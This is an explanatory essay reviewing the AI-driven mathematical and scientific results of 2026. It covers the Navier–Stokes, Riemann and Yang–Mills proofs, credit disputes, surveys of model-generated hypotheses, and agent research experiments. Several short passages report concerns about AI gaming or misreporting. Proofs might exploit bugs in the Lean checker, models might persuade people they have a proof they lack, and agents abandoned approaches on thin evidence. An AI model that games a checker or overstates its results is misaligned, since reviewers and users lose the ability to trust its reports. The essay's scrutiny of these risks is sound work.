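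By this measure, AI may be better than people at problems with short but unpopular hints, and no better at problems with long ones. Gowers doesn't expect that to last, and he bets that models will soon solve problems that nobody can dismiss afterwards as easier than they looked. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, without hesitation.

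### Navier–Stokes and the outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

The left side is the acceleration of the fluid, whose velocity is u. The right side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure p, the drag from viscosity ν, and any outside force f, such as stirring. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means that the fluid does not compress. The Millennium problem is whether a motion that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

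The Clay Mathematics Institute offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that without an outside force a smooth start always leads to smooth motion, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that the motion can break down in those spaces, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. In the paper's solution, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex spirals inwards, stretching as it speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite.

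The force makes the problem easier because you can choose any motion and calculate the f that makes the equation true. But if the motion reaches infinite speed, f will normally become infinite too, and the force will no longer be smooth. The hard part is finding a motion whose huge terms cancel. In the simpler equation dv/dt = v² + f, the speed v = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, but dv/dt and v² both equal 1/(1 − t)², so f can be zero. OpenAI's agents had to find a similar cancellation among all the terms of the real equation. Their result leaves A and B open because it doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force.

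The agents ran on a newer model than the one that had solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt, and they had more help. OpenAI gave the positive and negative versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, along with some easier problems. On one of these, about 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used the coding tool Codex to pass the best insights between groups. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed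 by credit controversy* (2026).

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

A rumour about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge started OpenAI's effort. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force. They had used both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and their Codex sessions contained drafts of the project.

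Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had seen those sessions. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked about training. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and it acknowledges their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. But it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It considers this unlikely and points out that the proofs differ greatly.

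Even if everyone acted honestly, the uncertainty matters for judging originality, because a model that had learned from drafts of a closely related solution would have had much less left to invent. Only OpenAI could search the training data for such drafts.

### Where the Navier–Stokes result stands

Mathematicians generally accept that OpenAI's agents proved C and D. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the forced breakdown among theorems that a computer has checked down to the rules of logic. Hales published it three days after Hansen's team reported the mismatch between the Lean proof and the written one. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that the models may have found two different proofs.

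The mismatch partly explains the complaint that people have learned little from the result. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many of them criticised AI companies for flooding the field with almost impenetrable papers. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

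On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a breakdown with no outside force. This stronger result would settle the case that OpenAI's proof leaves open. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside the team had checked the proof, which depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Tao found the paper readable but incomplete.

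### The Jacobian conjecture and the October results

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. It says that if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same everywhere and not zero, then another set of polynomials can undo the map. A counterexample that people found with AI in 2026 shows that the conjecture is false. The counterexample is easy to check. One calculation confirms that the determinant is a nonzero constant, and another that two different points land in the same place, so nothing could undo the map. Neither calculation explains how anyone could have thought of the formulas, so a reader can be certain of the result without knowing whether it involved a new method.

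OpenAI's October release was much larger, though counts of its results differ. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in the 722 manuscripts, probably because several manuscripts can belong to one result, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706. Most came from a single prompt, which makes it hard to credit a human collaborator with the mathematics.

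One of the results was a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. The model had therefore found a short argument that generations of number theorists had missed, but its proof obscured the argument so much that an expert needed weeks to extract it.

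Experts have examined few of the other results so closely. In November Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof that an AI has written in Lean:

- Does the formal statement match the problem as mathematicians understand it?
- Does the code run without errors?
- Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard remarked that nobody had yet run the tests for the last two on many of the October results, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

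OpenAI announced three larger results on 26 October. The first would settle, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about how much space a needle needs to point in every direction. The second is a fast algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow any method for solving certain logic puzzles must be. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that two of the computer scientists who proposed that hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to help lead an independent review.

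The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. On 10 November the committee of physicists said it was satisfied that the model had put the theory on a firm mathematical footing, which is half of another Millennium problem. Its members had checked that the Lean code addressed the right question, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to formulate the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," he said. That would make the proof a level 2 result on an enormous scale. The other half of the problem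 has nothing like Balaban's work to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes in a complex number and gives out another. It proposes that, apart from some well-understood cases, all the inputs for which the function gives zero lie on the line where the real part is exactly 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given point stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it.

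On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of checked mathematics, certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to affect the rest. They also had a definition of the hypothesis that experts had agreed on beforehand, which answers Buzzard's first question better than a definition supplied with the proof could.

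Alpöge and Claude collaborated for months. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him. He credits it with deciding how long to make a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, as International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. He isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and has warned that his summary of them may make no sense.

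This result ought to be the best test of originality so far, because Tao had said in March what he expected a proof to need. He said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a solution requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October he still thought the hypothesis was beyond current AI and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argues that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell, and compares the proof to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. But Zador says he is no mathematician, and his analysis of the proof was automated.

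Tao's first impression was that the argument draws on much of the Langlands programme, a web of links between number theory and other fields, and on arithmetic geometry. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, sees in it most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Both descriptions suggest that the argument recombines existing ideas on a huge scale, but they could also fit Tao's second possibility, a connection that nobody had made before. Nobody will know which it is until someone has understood the argument.

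### The attempts that failed

Successes alone can't show how good models are at research. If a model solves 3% of the problems it tries, a company that gives it 1,000 problems will have about 30 results to announce. A model that solves 90% would produce as many from about 33 problems, and the announcements would look the same.

In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems, or about 3%, within a fixed budget. With so few successes, the true rate for similar problems could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%, and a bigger budget might raise it. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the answers were already known. Open problems are harder on average, since they are the ones people have failed to solve, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But anyone who had used the Tier 4 score to forecast success on open problems would have greatly overestimated it.

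The companies publish much less about their failures, and Tao has complained that they withhold them. When OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, it said it had tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many problems there were or how many the model failed to solve. It did publish how often its models succeed on the unit distance problem with different amounts of thinking time, but only after it knew they could solve it. Wood warns that people who read about a success never see all the times an AI wrongly claimed to have a proof. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find one.

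The Navier–Stokes effort gives a better idea of how many problems were tried for each one solved. OpenAI tried all six unsolved Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The six attempts and work on easier problems used about 300 billion tokens, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. These results still don't give a reliable failure rate, because staff moved agents away from the other five problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

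A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI set up has recommended that companies publish how they select their tasks. If companies also listed the problems they tried without success, outsiders could calculate the success rate and see which kinds of problems the models fail to solve. Litt notes that the best autonomous results so far have come from working through entire lists of problems, so the companies must already have most of this information.

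### Which levels have the results reached?

Models have clearly reached level 2, with results that would make a mathematician famous. The unit distance and Yang–Mills proofs both use known tools in new ways.

Level 3 is harder to judge this soon, because a method's value becomes clear when other people use it. The use of fields of growing degree in plane geometry is one candidate, although it ran into obstacles in the first two places Sawin tried it. The algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis may be a stronger candidate if it survives review, since an algorithm is a method and this one would apply to a whole class of problems. Parts of the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs may also qualify. All four date from the second half of the year or depend on work that mathematicians have only just begun to understand, so the lack of a confirmed level 3 result is weak evidence that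 models can't produce one.

Nothing from 2026 looks like level 4. People posed all of these problems, in terms that people had already defined. Wood's remark about attention applies here too, since the companies asked for solutions to famous problems and rarely for new theories. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

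The results don't show which kind of scaling was responsible. OpenAI says the model behind the unit distance proof was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics, which counts against the idea that such results need a specialised system. But a general-purpose model can still have been trained on a lot of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result combined a newer model with thousands of agents, and the Riemann proof also involved an expert who worked with the model for months.

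### Is a proof that nobody understands a discovery?

Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians learn little from confirmation alone. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of Oxford, quoted in the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof without fully understanding it. For those who share this view, a proof matters because of what people learn from it, and they have learned almost nothing from 17 million lines of code that nobody can read.

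One reply is that a correct answer is useful even without an explanation. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems are now proven. An answer is even more useful when it contradicts what people believed. Mathematicians can stop trying to prove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, computer scientists have to reconsider how fast they can hope to solve many practical problems.

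A correct answer also gives people something to work on. Alpöge admits that his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Radziwiłł's half page is an encouraging precedent, as is Sawin's improvement of the unit distance result, which came before the public announcement. Not every proof will be shortened as much. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says that checking the unit distance proof went smoothly partly because it is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one.

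The number theorist Frank Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge. He borrowed Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and said that Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. The image is a little unfair to Alpöge and Claude, because nearly all the books in such a library are nonsense, and picking out the right one takes as much information as writing it.

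Human understanding is also an imperfect test of whether a proof is correct. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and Conrad had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

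## How model-generated ideas fare in the empirical sciences

A computer can check a Lean proof that no mathematician understands, but biologists have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right. Before running one, they have to decide that the idea is worth testing. SciAidanBench measured how many scientific ideas a model could produce, but no scientist judged whether the ideas were good. Other researchers have asked scientists to rate models' written ideas, and a few have paid people to carry the ideas out.

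### What 6,749 scientists thought of the ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran what they call the largest evaluation of this kind. They collected 121,640 preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. Then they took these steps:

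1. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background to it and the authors' own hypotheses.
2. A program discarded any background or puzzle that gave the authors' hypotheses away.
3. Language models, 26 in all, proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.
4. The paper's authors received five clearly different model hypotheses. They rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it.

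Bao and colleagues excluded about 22% of the responses as low quality, which left 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, or about one scientist for every 18 papers. The respondents resembled the non-respondents in age, productivity, citations and previous use of AI. They may still have been more curious about AI than non-respondents, or more annoyed by it, which is harder to check.

The scientists' average ratings for novelty and feasibility were near the middle of the 1-to-9 scale in every field. These ratings are hard to interpret because the scientists didn't rate any human ideas for comparison, and a colleague's idea might also have got a 5. Ideas in social science scored lowest on novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst where researchers disagree about the basics, since there is no consensus to imitate.

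Scientists cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A model that learned to please these scientists would therefore propose fairly safe ideas.

The scientists also preferred ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues measured how similar each model idea was to the scientists' own hypotheses, with a score of 1 for identical meaning. Among ideas that a scientist rated equally good, a rise of 0.1 in similarity went with a rise of 0.13 points in willingness to adopt, about as much as an extra point for novelty. Scientists also rated the more similar ideas as less novel and more likely to be true. The higher rating for truth needn't be a bias, because the scientists had already tested their own hypotheses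 and knew the results. But the preference among equally rated ideas is still a problem for anyone using such ratings to look for originality, since an idea that nobody in the field would have had starts at a disadvantage.

### A narrow range, and few null hypotheses

Models without a reasoning stage proposed hypotheses for a given paper that resembled each other more closely than those of any other group, a pattern Bao and colleagues call a "hivemind". Reasoning models covered a wider range, and size alone did not explain the difference. This counts against the view that making pre-trained models larger will by itself make them more original. It is unclear whether the thinking time or the extra reinforcement learning widened the range, because reasoning models have both. It is also unclear from the data whether reasoning models cover as wide a range as people do.

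Every model, including two agent systems designed for research, proposed null hypotheses even less often than scientists, who rarely propose them. A null hypothesis is a claim that there is no effect or no relationship, for example that a vitamin does not prevent colds. The likely reason is that most failures stay in notebooks and rejected grant applications, so they are missing from the scientific record, as sceptics had already pointed out.

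The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors who found no effect may have written their hypothesis afterwards to match that result. A user who wants a null hypothesis can also ask a model for one. It is harder to know which null result would surprise the field, and the survey didn't test that.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether models could replace the scientists as judges, which would provide the critic that a program such as Branwen's daydreaming loop needs. The three models' ratings never correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35, and the models' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar weakness in models' reviews of papers, which focus on technical validity and address novelty less than experts' reviews do.

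A small model did better after Bao and colleagues trained it on the scientists' ratings. Given two ideas in biology, it picked the one that the scientist had found more novel 69% of the time. On a different task, judging which of two papers was better, pairs of human reviewers at academic conferences agreed 61% of the time. So a model can learn scientists' taste, but a reward based on taste could still lead it away from the truth, and would favor ideas like the scientists' own.

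The survey covers no reasoning models newer than o3's generation, so its results provide little evidence about the models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

### What happened when people carried the ideas out

Earlier surveys had been encouraging. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research group leaders gave 4,451 ratings to model-generated ideas, scoring about a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest.

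Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a model's ideas with people's. They asked 49 researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics and ranked them, and the study used the highest-ranked ones. A model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal who had produced them. In 298 reviews, 79 experts gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

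The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it in only the top 43% of their own past ideas. The experts also barely agreed about which ideas were good, scoring 56% on a measure where guessing would give 50%. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct, so asking it for more soon stopped helping.

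In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier comparison. Each researcher got an idea at random from topics they knew, without being told whether it was one of the 19 from people or the 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

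| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures, which is good evidence that the model's ideas had looked better than they were. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the model's ideas were worse than people's.

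One possible reason is that the agent chose its ideas by ranking written proposals, which would favour ideas that read well as proposals. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an idea doesn't become less new when it fails. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see how close a method is to earlier work. Most scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with those given afterwards. The ratings in Bao and colleagues' survey were all given before any experiments.

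### Agents that carry out their own research

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones can test their own ideas in AI research, where an experiment is a program and needs no laboratory. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data has drifted away from what a model can handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for its experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

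This avoids a weakness of ordinary peer review, where a developer can submit many papers and announce the one that gets through. The Economist reports that Sakana AI's "AI scientist" wrote a paper that passed the first round of review for a top conference. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the paper was one of three that Sakana submitted to a workshop at the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The graders still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality got 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other, the highest or joint highest mark each received, so it was not the main complaint.

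Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches, but the agents did poorly once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the persona project, the agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, on thin evidence, and then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

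Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation, whose core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the team published the reviews and many of the logs, and a second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

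The same model did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Its agents tried to train smaller language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each behaviour at once. For up to two days, each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score, read the other agents' results and tried again.

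The score combined several tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0. This stops an agent from scoring well by improving on only one test.

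For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The score is a geometric mean, so one weak test result is enough to make it zero. An agent that got a zero could fix the problem half an hour later.

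The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement noise, the best score would still overstate its method's quality by about 2.6 standard deviations. The winning methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen, so they weren't just lucky, but we can't infer from this how large their lead over the human ideas was.

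Most of the methods were not very original. Of those for the habit of agreeing with users, 98% were versions of one technique, which built on a published method. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for one behaviour and from 42 to 66 for another. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41. The more novel methods did at least as well on the tests the agents were working towards, but in a separate audit, one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse. Newer models can therefore produce less obvious ideas when required to, though the novelty scores came from the kind of automatic judge that agreed poorly with scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey.

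### Why the same model succeeded and failed

Both projects used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why their results differed. The feedback probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic's agents got a numerical score after every half-hour experiment, so they could drop poor methods and build on good ones without understanding why they failed or worked. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test got written criticism that mixed fatal faults with trivial ones, and they had to judge which was which. They also had to decide whether a failed experiment counted against a hypothesis or was just too small.

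People had already done the corresponding work for Anthropic's agents by choosing the behaviours and building the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that without such tests, research by AI agents could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' test did notice such errors, but they had spent months on the same questions.

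The human baselines also differed. Anthropic's agents competed with ideas that people developed in at most eight hours and could not revise, while the other agents had to match papers that took months. If Anthropic let its 28 researchers see their scores and revise their methods for two days, the gap might shrink or disappear.

These results fit the view that models do best where checking is easy, although METR's flat figures for algorithms show that easy checking doesn't guarantee progress. The results also suggest that having a first idea is no longer the hardest part for a model, since the agents began with hypotheses that experts respected but failed to develop them.

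### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result of a research group it had formed that spring, a discovery in biology described in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The group was looking for unusual relatives of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 enzyme genes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The row was next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats. Anthropic named the system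 ART.

Anthropic's staff chose the type of enzyme, gave the initial instructions and ran every laboratory experiment, while the agents decided which leads to follow. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* in The Indian Express, Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein. Biologists have long looked for new systems by examining which genes sit next to each other, so this would be a level 2 result.

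Even that claim is disputed. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Irish Times, describes objections from Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen. He said that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work.

This resembles Buckmaster's question about Navier–Stokes. If the group's conversations had reached Claude through training, it might have been retrieving an answer, which is level 1. If they hadn't, Claude found in 21 hours something that specialists had already found, which would still be impressive. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the conversations began.

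The objection also supports Anthropic's finding in one respect, since the pattern is less likely to be a mistake if a separate group had found the same system. Anyone can also look for the pattern in the DNA sequences. The other independent evidence is limited. When Anthropic announced the result, no outside scientists had reviewed the preprint. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but in remarks that Anthropic released. A Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that scientists could already make such discoveries with existing methods.

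Nobody yet knows what ART does. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that the repeats produced distinct short RNAs in Anthropic's laboratory. But the headline is premature, because nobody has shown that ART edits genes. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary and "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". Finding out will take slow laboratory work that a thousand more agents wouldn't speed up much.

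### A theory of quantum gravity

Gravity is the one fundamental force for which physicists have no agreed quantum theory. Their usual calculations give infinite answers at very high energies. For the other forces, they can absorb the infinities into a few measured quantities, such as the charge of the electron, but for gravity they would need infinitely many.

On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint in which he claims to get finite answers for gravity in empty space. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens, and that OpenAI provided the computing power. With so much text, it would be hard to separate his ideas from the model's, even with a complete record of their exchanges. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance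 behind the work, but he was not a neutral judge because his company was involved in it.

The preprint claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies. It also claims to reproduce a known formula for the entropy of a black hole, which in suitable units is

entropy = area of the horizon ÷ 4

along with a well-known correction to it. Any theory of quantum gravity should pass these tests. But Chandrasekaran and the model both knew the right answers in advance, and a long calculation can drift towards the answer its author expects. String theory and loop quantum gravity, which are very different from each other, also give the entropy formula in some cases, so getting it right doesn't show that a theory is correct. A direct test would need particle energies about a million billion times higher than those of the largest collider.

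Other physicists were critical. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that he blamed on the use of AI, and Peter Woit called the preprint a "publicity stunt". IO+ collected these reactions a week after the preprint appeared, too soon for anyone to have checked 83 pages of new physics thoroughly. Lean can't be used to check whether the theory is right either, because nobody has written down a statement that a theory of quantum gravity must satisfy. For Yang–Mills theory, mathematicians had agreed beforehand on what a solution had to prove.

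The approach is only a claim for now, but if it works, it could be at level 3 or even level 4, higher than anything in the mathematics of 2026. Physicists could start by redoing the calculation for gravity without matter at second order, the lowest order at which the usual method gives an infinite answer, to see whether Chandrasekaran's version gives a finite one.

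## Whether a model can form a concept that its training data lack

The strongest sceptical claim is that language models can apply and combine existing frameworks but can't replace one. The claim would be false if Chandrasekaran's theory of quantum gravity proved correct and his records showed that the central idea came from GPT-6 Astra. The theorems of 2026 don't test the claim, because people had posed all those problems in existing terms.

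*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the claim. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he helped build AlphaProof, so he has no general doubts about machine reasoning. He argues that the language models of January 2026 could not have invented general relativity, the theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, even if they had known what Einstein knew.

### Three kinds of inference

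Zahavy takes his terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained them with a bag of beans.

| Kind of inference | What you know | What you conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans came from the bag, and they are white | All the beans in the bag are white |
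| Abduction | All the beans in the bag are white, and there are white beans on the table | The beans on the table came from the bag |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction proposes a cause for something surprising, and the cause may be wrong. The white beans, for example, could have come from the kitchen.

The beans require no new concept, because everybody can see the bag. The Decoder reports that Zahavy thinks models can do this ordinary kind of abduction, as when a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. He doubts that they can do what the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls manipulative abduction, which here means acting on an imagined situation, seeing what happens, and so inventing a cause that nobody has words for yet. In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein similarly described discovery as a jump from experience to a set of axioms, followed by logical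 deduction of consequences that people can test.

Zahavy accepts that models can do nearly everything except make the jump to new physical assumptions. He thinks a modern model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Grossmann had a formula very close to the right one, but he and Einstein dropped it because they wrongly believed it contradicted Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity.

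Most published tests measure abilities that Zahavy agrees models have. *The Socratic PAUSE* says that the limit he describes "remains debated" because laboratories have confirmed predictions from Google's co-scientist. But the co-scientist's hypotheses explained new facts within existing biology, which is ordinary abduction. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) gave 14 models problems with a familiar default answer, then added conditions that ruled it out. On the main set, three commercial models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 calls without the conditions, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 calls with them. Models can evidently abandon a default answer when given conditions that rule it out, but Einstein had to work out for himself which conditions a theory of gravity should meet.

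### A theory with almost no errors to correct

A model in training learns from its errors, and Zahavy argues that Newton's theory left almost no errors to learn from. Its one known failure was Mercury's orbit, which slowly rotates around the Sun. The orbit rotated 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, or about one 12-millionth of a full circle each time Mercury went around the Sun.

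Astronomers had a sensible explanation for this. Le Verrier had already found Neptune from its effect on Uranus, so he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to account for Mercury. Zahavy suspects that an AI system would have done the same, even if it had looked for the simplest theory as well as the most accurate one. A standard way to combine the two aims is to prefer the theory with the smallest

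total length = length of the theory + length of the errors it leaves

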